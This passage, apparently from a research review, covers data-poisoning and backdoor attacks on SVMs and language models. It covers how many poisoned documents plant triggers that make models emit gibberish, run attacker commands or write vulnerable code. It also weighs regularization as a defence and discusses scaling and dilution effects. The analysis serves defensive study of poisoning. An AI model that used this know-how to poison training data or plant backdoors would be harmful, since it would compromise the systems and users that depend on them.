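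Belief may not be the whole explanation. The declarations used more than twice as many writing styles as the demonstrations, and that variety alone could help a backdoor carry over to new situations. Demonstrations can also work well with other payloads, since Zhang and colleagues used them for the gibberish and context extraction attacks that survived post-training.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tests poison meant to make models prefer one company's products to another's, without a trigger. Some of the poison had labels for the user and the assistant, some had labels for the question and the answer, and some had no labels. After clean instruction tuning, the unlabelled text had almost no remaining effect on the two largest models, which had 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. This result doesn't contradict the success of stated rules, because the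 unlabelled text was still a demonstration, with a question followed by an answer.

The same experiment conflicts with the idea that larger models retain poison better. With the labelled conversations, a model with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of the poison's effect after instruction tuning, while the two largest retained less than 15%. In the agent experiment, however, success with declarations rose with every increase in model size. The payloads differ, and the two sets of models overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, so neither trend is a safe guide to much larger models.

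Both poison designs are optimization-free, because writing the documents required no calculation through the victim or a surrogate. Yet they produced very different results with the same model, trigger and share of tokens. The researchers also put considerable work into the documents, using a language model to write them on thousands of technical topics and in many styles while keeping the link between trigger and payload fixed. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim can still benefit greatly from knowing what kind of text works, and can learn this from published research.

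### How many documents the harder payload needs

At 4 billion parameters, a poison rate of 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish attack needed. The main experiment doesn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as models grow, because all three model sizes trained on the same amount of text. The researchers also ran smaller tests with fixed numbers of poisoned documents, in which larger models trained on proportionally more text. For declarations with the rare string, the table shows the share of prompts that produced the payload within 32 tries after all post-training.

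| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the bottom row shows that one run is weak evidence. With 50,000 documents, the medium-sized model was far more vulnerable than the smaller and larger ones. The 4-billion-parameter model also did worse with 50,000 documents than with 2,500, which the researchers attributed to chance.

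With 2,500 poisoned documents, a poison rate of 0.0005%, the model produced the payload 0.07% of the time in a single try, compared with 4% for a model that started from the same random seed and was trained at the full 0.1% poison rate. The 0.07% rate is very small but distinguishable from zero, because the same model never produced the payload on these tasks without the trigger.

With the ordinary string, 250 documents produced no payloads at any of the three model sizes, and 2,500 produced none at the two smaller sizes. The 250-document figure therefore doesn't apply to an agent that must run a specific command after full post-training. This payload may need many more documents, but the results don't suggest that it needs a fixed percentage of the training data either. With 50,000 documents, the attack succeeded much more often on the 1.7-billion-parameter model than on the smallest model,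 even though a much smaller share of the larger model's training data was poisoned.

The evidence has its largest gap for the strongest attack, which used the ordinary string on the 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers tested 250 documents, which failed completely, and about 500,000, which succeeded on more than nine prompts in ten. The number an attacker would need could be almost anywhere between those two figures.

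## Is the difference due to the model or to the attacker's goal?

The 2012 attack was an availability attack on an SVM, while the recent ones plant backdoors in language models. Because the model and the goal changed together, comparing these attacks can't show which change made it unnecessary to optimize the poison. It can help to look at backdoors in SVMs and at poison that makes a language model worse on ordinary text. If the difference is due to the model, a backdoor in an SVM should take careful optimization. If it is due to the goal, a crude trigger should work on an SVM too, and making a language model worse on ordinary text should take much more poison than planting a backdoor.

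### A patch in the corner of a digit

A linear SVM that tells 7s from 1s can hold a backdoor in pixels that ordinary digits don't use. Suppose the bottom right corner is dark in every clean image. Since $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, clean images contribute nothing to the weights in that corner. The attacker now copies $m$ images of a 7, adds the same bright patch to the corner of each copy, and labels the copies "1" (the class with $y = +1$). Only these copies affect the corner's weights. If $\tau$ is the list of the patch's pixel values, adding the patch to a new image raises its score by

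$$w \cdot \tau = \Bigl(\sum_{i \in \text{poison}} \alpha_i\Bigr) \lVert \tau \rVert^2 \le C\, m\, \lVert \tau \rVert^2,$$

because no coefficient can exceed $C$.

For a 3 by 3 patch of fully bright pixels, $\lVert \tau \rVert^2$ is 9. An image of a 7 with a score of $-2$ crosses the boundary if the patch adds more than 2. With 75 poisoned images and $C = 0.01$, the patch can add up to 6.75, which is more than enough. With $C = 0.001$, it can add at most 0.675, and the backdoor fails on this image. A 6 by 6 patch has four times as many pixels and raises the limit at $C = 0.001$ to 2.7.

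The attacker doesn't have to compute anything here, because no clean image counteracts the poison's effect on the corner's weights. An attacker who wants errors on ordinary digits has to change the weights on pixels that those digits use. Clean images also affect those weights, so the exact position of a poison point starts to matter.

The bound also suggests that one poisoned example could work if the trigger were strong enough. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single example can backdoor a linear classifier even when the attacker lacks full knowledge.

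### How easily a classifier learns a backdoor

In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) tested simple triggers on linear SVMs, SVMs with an RBF kernel, two other linear classifiers and neural networks. They used pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (photographs from ten ImageNet classes), with 1,500 training images per pair. The trigger was a patch in the bottom right corner for MNIST and CIFAR-10 (with random pixel values for MNIST), and a pattern spread over the whole image for Imagenette.

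Except in the experiments that varied the poison rate, 10% of the training images carried a trigger and the label of the other class. Each class had its own trigger, because a linear classifier can't learn a single trigger that makes it mistake each class for the other. In the calculation above, a patch that raises the score of a 7 also raises the score of a 1.

To see how easily a classifier picks up the backdoor, they gave the poisoned images a weight $\beta$ in the training problem and raised it from 0 to 1:

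$$w^\star(\beta) = \arg\min_w \Bigl[\ \sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(w) + \beta \sum_{\text{poison}} \ell(w) + \lambda\, \Omega(w) \Bigr].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one image, $\Omega$ is a penalty on large weights, and a high $\lambda$ again means strong regularization, like a low $C$. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images, scored against the attacker's labels, as $\beta$ rises. If the curve drops steeply near $\beta = 0$, the classifier learns the backdoor from very little poison.

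The steepness at that point is

$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta}\right|_{\beta=0} = -\,\nabla_w L^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_w L_p ,$$

where $L$ is the loss on the triggered test images, $L_p$ is the loss on the poisoned training images, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the clean training problem. This is the implicit differentiation that drove the 2012 attack, but here it measures a classifier's vulnerability and plays no part in designing the poison. In a corner that is always dark, the clean images add no curvature, so $H$ contains only the regularization term there. Halving $\lambda$ therefore roughly doubles the corner's contribution to the slope.

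Cinà and colleagues then rescale the result to

$$\theta = -\frac{2}{\pi} \arctan\left(\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta}\right|_{\beta=0}\right),$$

which runs from $-1$ to 1. Higher values mean faster learning.

They compared poison rates of 1%, 10% and 20%. The curves became steeper as the rate rose and as $\lambda$ fell. Flexible classifiers learned the backdoor quickly even at a low poison rate, and their loss on clean test images hardly changed even at a high rate. Learning also sped up when they doubled the sides of the patch, from 3 to 6 pixels on digits and from 8 to 16 on CIFAR-10, or made the Imagenette pattern more visible. The poison rate, $\lambda$ and the size or visibility of the trigger are also the three factors in the bound for the linear SVM. When a linear SVM learned the backdoor, its weights grew, with high values in the corner that held the trigger.

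The neural networks were two sizes of ResNet, a standard image classifier, trained on all ten Imagenette classes. The table shows the share of triggered images they assigned to the attacker's chosen class after 10 and 50 epochs (passes through the training data).

| Network | Poison rate | Success, 10 epochs | Success, 50 epochs | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5% | 41.6% | 52.6% | 95.9–97.4% |
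| ResNet18 | 15% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 95.7–97.2% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 72.0% | 80.7% | 97.8–98.8% |
| ResNet50 | 15% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 98.3–98.9% |

Tripling the poison more than doubled the attack's success rate in the smaller network after 10 epochs. It changed clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point in every case. The larger network was more vulnerable at both poisoning rates.

The slope is less informative for these networks. The exact formula is unstable for deep networks, so Cinà and colleagues estimated the slope by training with a small positive $\beta$ and measuring the change in loss. With $\beta = 0.01$, ResNet18 had a slope of 0.9955 after 10 epochs at both poison rates, although the backdoor succeeded 42% of the time at one rate and 88% at the other. A steep initial slope evidently doesn't guarantee that the network learns the backdoor well.

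### Regularization against backdoors

Some settings give high accuracy on clean images while the backdoor fails, which is the most useful finding for a defender. Clean accuracy changes little with regularization on these tasks. In one set of experiments, Cinà and colleagues varied $\lambda$ for the linear classifiers from 0.001 to 10,000, and clean accuracy stayed above 90% on both digits and CIFAR-10. A developer can therefore regularize much more strongly than high accuracy requires, which leaves the classifier too little freedom to learn both the task and the trigger.

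For SVMs with an RBF kernel, the best combination was strong regularization and a low $\gamma$, which makes the boundary smoother. With strong regularization and a high $\gamma$, clean accuracy on one task fell to 75%. For linear classifiers, one sentence in the paper places the safe region at weak regularization, but this looks like a mistake, since the learning curves and the conclusion both point to strong regularization. Larger or more visible triggers shrink the safe region for every type of classifier.

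Regularization also weakened the availability attacks in the experiments by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, where tuning $\lambda$ on clean validation data was enough to raise it. A backdoor barely changes the loss on such data, so ordinary tuning gives a developer no reason to choose stronger regularization.

Cinà and colleagues advise developers to regularize as much as they can while accepting a small loss of accuracy. They also suggest using the slope to compare settings, since computing it for a convex classifier doesn't require retraining on poisoned data each time. But the calculation needs images with a trigger, and a real defender doesn't know what the attacker's trigger looks like. A made-up patch might work for linear classifiers, where the patch's size and brightness matter more than its exact pattern. It would be less informative if the attacker uses a different kind of trigger.

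### General damage to a language model

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how poisoned training data affects a language model's performance on ordinary text. They trained models with 135, 388, 490, 774 and 1,287 million parameters from scratch, using a design similar to OLMo, an open model family. The smallest trained on 8.7 billion tokens and the largest on 39.9 billion. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean model with the same architecture, token count and training schedule. The poison was random text in one series of runs and French translations of English documents in another.

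They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text,

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is poison's share of the training tokens. If poison raises perplexity from 20 to 21, $\Delta$ is 0.05. The results roughly followed a power law, $\Delta \approx k\,\varepsilon^a$. With an exponent $a$ of 1, ten times as much poison does ten times as much damage. With an exponent of 2, it does a hundred times as much.

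The fitted exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. It started near 1, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models, so the damage depended less and less on the poison rate. In the larger models it rose towards a value between 1 and 2. At the end of the planned training, both the exponent and the constant $k$ were higher for larger models. The largest model trained on about twice as many tokens as the formula for the other four would give, so longer training may explain part of this trend.

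An exponent below 2 is unexpected, because smooth theory predicts exactly 2. A model with one parameter $\theta$ shows why. Suppose the clean loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and the loss on poison is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$. Training on a mixture minimizes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 + \varepsilon\,\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2,$$

and the solution is $\theta = \varepsilon$. The parameter moves in proportion to the poison, but it starts at the bottom of the clean loss, where the curve is flat. The clean loss therefore rises by only $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2$. Halder and colleagues prove the same for any number of parameters. If the losses are smooth and the clean model sits at a minimum that curves upwards in every direction, then

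$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g, \qquad \text{rise in clean loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, g^{\top} H^{-1} G\, H^{-1} g .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the poison's loss minus the gradient of the clean loss, $H$ is the curvature of the clean training loss, and $G$ is the curvature of the loss on clean evaluation data. For small changes, $\Delta$ is about equal to the rise in loss, so the two have the same exponent.

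Real training runs stop before they reach the bottom, and Halder and colleagues build their explanation on this. They argue that a language model's loss has a great many nearly flat directions, along which training makes slow progress. Longer training reduces the clean error left in those directions, in proportion to $T^{-b}$ for a training time $T$. It also gives the poison more time to push the parameters along them, in proportion to $T^{c}$. When training stops near the point where these effects balance, the exponent is

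$$a = \frac{2b}{b+c},$$

which lies between 1 and 2 if $b$ is greater than $c$. They measured the flat directions in a model with 168 million parameters. Putting that measurement into the simplest version of their formula gives an exponent of about 1.14. They call the explanation a modelling hypothesis, because it assumes, among other things, that their training runs happened to stop near the balance point.

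They also found an exact solution for a simplified linear model, where the exponent depends on the amount of data per parameter. In one case, it is 1 if data is ample and 0.5 if data is scarce. Ample data gives every parameter many clean examples, which dilute the poison, but when data is scarce, a poisoned example can affect a parameter that has hardly any clean examples to outweigh it. The 2012 digit experiment resembles the scarce case, with 784 pixels and only 100 clean images. For language models, this means a power law fitted at high poison rates may not hold at very low ones.

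This experiment is an imperfect test of an availability attack. Each poisoned text imitated a conversation in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger, so the models could learn to produce gibberish or French only when they saw the trigger. An attacker who wanted general damage would leave the trigger out, and might do more harm with the same number of tokens. The poisoned and clean models also trained on the same total amount of text, so the poison replaced some clean text. That alone would have raised clean perplexity a little.

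### The four combinations compared

| | Goal: make the model worse on ordinary inputs | Goal: plant a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| **SVM** | One computed image, added to 100 clean ones, raised the error on digits from 2–5% to 15–20%. | Triggers made without optimization work, unless regularization is strong. |
| **Language model** | Clean perplexity rises roughly as a power of the poison rate. | 250 documents make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger. |

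Neither row of the backdoor column contains optimized poison. Simple triggers work on SVMs, and they would have worked in 2012 if anyone had tried them on a weakly regularized classifier. The move from SVMs to language models therefore can't be the main reason backdoor attackers don't need gradients.

Researchers have pursued both goals against linear SVMs that distinguish the digits 7 and 1, which allows a closer comparison. Suya and colleagues added 3% of optimized poison and raised the error by only 2.4 percentage points. Cinà and colleagues used simple patches, which weakly regularized classifiers learned readily while their loss on clean digits barely changed. Although the training sets and poison rates differed, the model and the task were the same, and the backdoor was easier to achieve.

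Language models show a similar difference between the goals. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than backdoor researchers do because they wanted to measure a general loss of quality. If general damage were proportional to the poison rate, 250 documents in the largest model's training data (0.00016% of the tokens) would do about 6,250 times less damage than a rate of 1%. The power law may not extend that far down, but the general damage is probably small, since backdoored models scored almost the same as clean ones on standard tests. The same 250 documents are still enough to control what the model does after the trigger.

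A plausible reason is that clean data counteracts the poison more under one goal than the other. When the attacker wants to change the response to ordinary inputs, clean examples work directly against the poison, so the attacker needs either a substantial share of the data or, in a small dataset, optimized points that each have a larger effect. Clean examples contain almost no information about inputs with a rare trigger, so an attacker who uses one mainly needs enough poisoned examples for the model to associate the trigger with the intended response.

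The model still explains part of the contrast. An attacker who backdoors an SVM in this way has to control the labels of the poisoned images, whereas the text of a pretraining document serves as its own labels. A backdoor can only make an SVM choose the other class, but it can make a language model write an insult or run a command. A strongly regularized SVM may also not be flexible enough to learn a backdoor.

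The table can't show how much of the difference is due to the model and how much to the attacker's goal. Its cells report error on digits, trigger success and increase in perplexity, which can't be converted to a common scale. The datasets range from 100 images to 260 billion tokens. Only one cell contains poison computed with full knowledge of the learner, and an optimized availability attack on a language model might do much more damage than random text.

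The two newer experiments also don't separate poison count from poison rate. Cinà and colleagues kept the size of each training set fixed, and Halder and colleagues fixed the number of tokens for each model size, so count and rate rose together. The rate describes the general damage to a language model well, but that doesn't prove the rate causes the damage. A direct test would put the same number of poisoned examples in datasets of several sizes and train one kind of model on each, once with a trigger in the poisoned examples and once without. If the attacker's goal explains the difference, adding clean data should repair the general damage much faster than it removes the backdoor.

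## Why do simple trigger attacks keep working as models and datasets grow?

Developers usually train larger models on more text, so a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of the data. In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, this dilution didn't weaken the backdoor, even though the largest model trained on nearly 22 times as much text as the smallest. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be right. They imply different results when only the model grows, when only the dataset grows, or when the trigger also occurs in clean text.

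### Clean text seldom contradicts the payload

Clean examples counteract general damage but contain almost no information about a rare trigger, so adding more of them shouldn't weaken a backdoor. However, the weight training gives each example also affects whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the dataset.

A small hypothetical SVM problem shows why. Suppose a linear SVM trains on $n$ points and minimizes the usual objective, half the sum of the squared weights plus $C$ times the sum of the hinge losses. One input coordinate, the trigger, is 0 on every clean point and $s$ on each of $m$ poisoned points, all labeled $+1$. As with the patch in the corner of a digit, the trigger adds at most $mCs^2$ to an input's score.

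Suppose the other features give a triggered input a score of $-2$. With $s = 1$ and $C = 1$, the trigger adds at most $m$, the number of poisoned points, so the attacker needs at least 3 poisoned points to make the score positive, regardless of the dataset's size.

Now suppose the developer averages the losses instead of adding them up, with a regularization strength of 0.01:

$$\tfrac{0.01}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i)).$$

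Dividing every term by 0.01 leaves the solution unchanged and gives the usual objective with $C = 1/(0.01\,n)$, so a larger dataset now means a lower $C$.

| Training points $n$ | Minimum poison, losses added up ($C = 1$) | $C$, losses averaged | Minimum poison, losses averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.01 | 201 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 0.0001 | 20,001 |

With averaging, the attacker needs to poison slightly more than 2% of the data at any dataset size. Clean points have a 0 in the trigger coordinate in both versions, so they never contradict the backdoor. The number of poisoned points needed grows only because regularization keeps the trigger weight small while each poisoned point has less influence in a larger dataset. This number can therefore grow even when no clean data contradicts the backdoor.

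These numbers are minimums, and the calculation fixes the score from the other features at $-2$. In a real SVM, that score would also change with the poison, $C$ and the amount of clean data.

Language-model training resembles the version that adds up the losses. In its simplest form, one update of the parameters $\theta$ is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B} \sum_{i \in \text{batch } t} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t),$$

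where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ is the number of texts in a batch and $\ell_i$ is the loss on text $i$. If training goes through the corpus once, each document takes part in one update, with weight $\eta/B$. Adding clean documents to the corpus adds updates but doesn't reduce this weight.

This is only an analogy, because a language model has no parameter that only the trigger uses, so later clean text can change how the model responds to it. Common training methods also rescale the updates and shrink all parameters slightly at each step. If a developer uses larger batches for a larger model without raising the learning rate to match, each document changes the model less. The learning rate also matters less than the formula predicts. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, a sixteenfold increase cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20, whereas the formula predicts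 about 6.

### Documents or updates

The number of training updates that contain poison may matter more than the number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues proposed this hypothesis because poison was less effective in Pythia when it was densely packed.

The update formula doesn't predict this directly, because ten poisoned texts contribute ten terms whether or not they share a batch. But training computes the gradients for all texts in a batch from the same parameters. If the texts are in separate batches, each one can build on the changes earlier ones made. Training methods that rescale updates may also limit how far a single batch can move the parameters. Souly and colleagues didn't test either possible cause.

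The hypothesis makes little practical difference if poison is sparse, as Souly and colleagues expect in realistic attacks. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random among tens of thousands of batches, nearly every one is the only poisoned document in its batch. The number of poisoned documents then nearly equals the number of updates containing poison, so an experiment with scattered poison can't show which of them matters.

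### What clean examples do to a backdoor

In the 161 fine-tuning runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples. There was no steady trend when the runs were grouped by the poisoned share of the training data.

Clean examples did affect when the payload appeared. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean as poisoned examples, 31 produced the payload on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. The rate was that low in only 7 of the 27 models trained on more poisoned than clean examples. Clean data thus made the payload less common on ordinary inputs, where the attacker wants normal behaviour anyway, but had little effect on the response to the trigger.

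These results fit the idea that clean data doesn't contradict the payload, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Success rates near the threshold also varied by chance, from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random seed.

A trigger can evidently work even if it appears in clean text, as long as the model doesn't learn a conflicting response from that text in the same situation. The more successful trigger in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* was a company name, which ordinary web pages may well contain.

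Neither these experiments nor those of Souly and colleagues deliberately varied how often the trigger appears in clean text. Both support the explanation indirectly, by showing that more clean data often makes little difference to the attack's success.

### Room for a second rule

Backdoored language models score about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so they must have learned the trigger in addition to their ordinary task. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out exactly when a binary classifier can learn both.

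Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from, $h^*$ the classifier that gives every input its true label, and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of ordinary inputs. The learner can memorize $k$ irrelevant sets on top of $h^*$ if there are $k$ non-overlapping, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ with the following property. For every way of assigning labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$ to the sets, some classifier $\hat{h}$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

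$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\bigr] = 1.$$

The memorization capacity is the largest such $k$. It measures how many extra rules the learner could adopt without making mistakes on ordinary inputs. For a backdoor, each set contains all the inputs of one class after the attacker has added a particular trigger.

Manoj and Blum prove that if the capacity for such sets is at least 1, some trigger works with high probability once the attacker has added enough examples, and that if the capacity is 0, no trigger can meet their conditions for success.

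The sufficient number of poisoned examples is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Bigl(V + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Bigr),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail and $\delta$ is the probability that the attack as a whole fails. $V$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can assign every possible combination of labels. The number of clean examples doesn't appear. As the clean dataset grows, poison can therefore become a vanishing share of the data and still succeed.

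The theorems depend on several assumptions:

- Some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ labels all ordinary inputs correctly, and each class makes up at least 2% of them.
- The learner chooses a classifier with the fewest possible training errors.
- The attacker controls the labels of the poisoned examples and knows the distribution of ordinary inputs and the true classifier.
- The trigger doesn't change an input's true label.

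The second assumption explains why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant here but not in the SVM that averages its losses. That SVM could use its spare coordinate to fit the poison, but regularization favors smaller weights even when they lead to errors on a few poisoned points. A learner that only minimizes training errors doesn't make this tradeoff.

A linear classifier has zero capacity if ordinary data fills a convex region without gaps and triggered inputs must also lie in that region. If the true boundary cuts the region in two, any shift or tilt of the boundary changes the labels of some ordinary inputs. The classifier therefore can't produce the labels the attacker wants without making mistakes on clean data.

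Suppose the inputs have $d$ features, ordinary data lies in a flat subspace with only $s$ dimensions, and the attacker can add any pattern to an input. The capacity of a linear classifier is then at least $d - s$. The always-dark corner of a digit image and the trigger coordinate in the SVM example both provide such spare dimensions. Manoj and Blum also prove that a randomly chosen direction works as a trigger if $d$ is large enough compared with $s$ and the classes have a clear margin between them. The attacker then doesn't need to know where the ordinary data lies or compute a gradient through the model.

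They also show that restricting the learner can prevent a backdoor. Suppose every clean point lies at least a distance $\gamma$ from the boundary and the trigger moves a point by at most $\gamma$. A learner that must keep this margin needs a gap of $2\gamma$ between points with opposite labels, but the trigger leaves the mislabelled points closer than that to their original class. With enough data, the learner can't fit the poisoned training set without violating the margin. Cinà and colleagues similarly found that strong regularization stops weak triggers.

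Memorization capacity better explains why the attacks keep working on larger datasets than why they keep working on larger models. The number of poisoned examples that the theorem shows to be sufficient rises with $V$, which is generally larger for more flexible classifiers. For a linear classifier with 784 pixels and an offset, $V$ is 785. If the attack is allowed to fail on 10% of triggered inputs, the formula gives nearly 8,000 poisoned examples, before a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. This is only an upper limit on what the attacker needs, and real attacks often need far fewer. It doesn't predict that 250 documents would be enough for language models of every size. Manoj and Blum did not measure memorization capacity in language models, and their theorems don't cover text generation.

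### Features that adapt to the trigger

Spare capacity doesn't explain why training would make use of it at a low poison rate. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a possible reason, which is that neural networks learn their own features. They study a single artificial neuron,

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c,$$

trained with squared loss on two classes of normally distributed data. The attacker moves a share $\pi$ of one class by a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed trigger direction and flips the labels.

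If $\beta$ is fixed at zero, the neuron is a linear classifier. A little poison then changes its weights in proportion to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input is displaced by $\alpha$, so its score changes in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$. If the neuron can also use its squared term and $u$ lines up with the trigger, $\beta$ grows in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$. The squared displacement adds another factor of $\alpha^2$, and the score changes in proportion to $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the same success rate at a lower poison rate, the attacker needs a trigger strength of

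$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \ \text{ (linear)}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \ \text{ (learned feature)}.$$

When the amount of poison falls to a hundredth, the trigger must be ten times as strong for a linear classifier but only about three times as strong for a neuron with the learned feature.

Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the near-constant count in language models, but it only partly explains that count. An attacker who adds the same number of examples to a dataset 22 times as large still needs a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, compared with 4.7 times for the linear classifier. Souly and colleagues didn't strengthen their trigger for larger models.

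The poison rate matters in this theory because clean inputs also vary in the trigger's direction. In the formulas, the necessary trigger strength is proportional to that variation (the paper's commentary wrongly states the reverse). If the variation shrinks to zero, so does the necessary strength, at any poison rate. The theory therefore supports the view that a weak trigger can work at a low poison rate when clean data contains nothing like it.

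The predicted exponents matched experiments on artificial data, some of which imitated the averages and variation of three image collections. In a separate test on the same four datasets, a neural network needed a weaker trigger when its features could change during training than when they were nearly fixed. The main experiments used poison rates of 1% to 36%, far above those in pretraining attacks, and none used a language model.

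### Larger models may need fewer examples

Larger models may also learn more from each example, which could make up for the smaller share of poison in their data. This explanation has direct evidence from language models. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned, and each model was trained for five passes over the data. Because every model had the same amount of data, the comparison isolates the effect of model size.

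Bowen and colleagues used three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about a politician, and a backdoor that makes the model write vulnerable code when the prompt mentions a certain year. They scored the unwanted behaviour from 0 to 1, subtracted the score each model had before fine-tuning, and related the result to the logarithm of model size. The last column below assumes that they used natural logarithms.

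| Poison | Has a trigger | Coefficient for model size (standard error) | p-value | Rise in score for a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | no | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Hostile answers | no | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Vulnerable code | yes | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | 0.06 |

All three trends point towards greater vulnerability in larger models, but after five passes only the two without a trigger are statistically significant, so the evidence is weakest for backdoors. The Gemma 2 series seemed to follow the opposite trend, at least for the poison without a trigger. Leaving it out makes the backdoor result, for vulnerable code, significant as well, but Bowen and colleagues singled it out after seeing the results. They suggest that its smaller models may be unusually vulnerable, or that training it on another model's outputs may play a part.

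A large model doesn't guarantee that the attack will work either. Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned four of OpenAI's GPT models, and most didn't learn the code backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 100 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned.

Earlier results were also mixed. Wan and colleagues found that, with 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified more than twice as many texts as one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the least affected in another experiment by Wan's group, where the poison was meant to make the models worse at other tasks.

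In pretraining, the best evidence comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where attacks were more successful on larger models even though all three sizes trained on the same amount of text. The researchers hypothesize that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, whereas Bowen and colleagues prefer the explanation that larger models learn faster. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because its test detects little before post-training.

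Bowen and colleagues also mention that fine-tuning may remove safety training more easily from larger models. This could explain the harmful answers in their experiments, but not why a base model without safety training learns to produce gibberish.

### Larger datasets can dilute what a model memorizes

The strongest evidence against a constant count comes from research on memorization. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. It inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts into the training data, and randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although some of the smaller collections used fewer levels. The inserted texts made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

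The 8-billion-parameter model memorized the same texts less well on nearly all measures when it trained on the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive data with more training text. The larger model also memorized texts after fewer repetitions than the smaller one, which supports the idea that larger models need fewer examples.

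In six more models with 1 billion parameters, memorization also depended on when the inserted texts appeared. A model trained on them only in the first quarter of training hadn't memorized them by the end, while one trained on them only in the last quarter had memorized more than one trained on them throughout. Later text can evidently erase what a model has learned if it isn't repeated.

Forgetting can make either the count or the rate decisive. As another made-up illustration, suppose each poisoned document strengthens an association by $a$, and clean training weakens the association exponentially with a time constant $\tau$. If $N$ poisoned documents are spread evenly over a training run of length $T$, the strength at the end is about

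$$a N \cdot \frac{\tau}{T}\bigl(1 - e^{-T/\tau}\bigr).$$

If forgetting is very slow compared with the training run, the factor after $N$ is close to 1 and only the count matters. If forgetting is fast, the factor is close to $\tau/T$, and the strength depends on the amount of poison per unit of training. Extending the run from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens without adding poison reduces the final strength by 69% if $\tau$ is 100 billion tokens, but by only 17% if $\tau$ is a trillion tokens.

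Differences in what the models had to learn may explain why Wei and colleagues found clear dilution and Souly and colleagues found almost none. The range of dataset sizes can't explain it, because the amount of training text for the same model varied by similar factors, fivefold in the first experiment and fourfold in the second. A model that memorizes a biography has to store particular names and dates, whereas a model that produces gibberish only has to spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary after the trigger, and all the poisoned documents teach it the same thing. This simple response may need fewer repetitions and fade more slowly, but neither experiment tested that.

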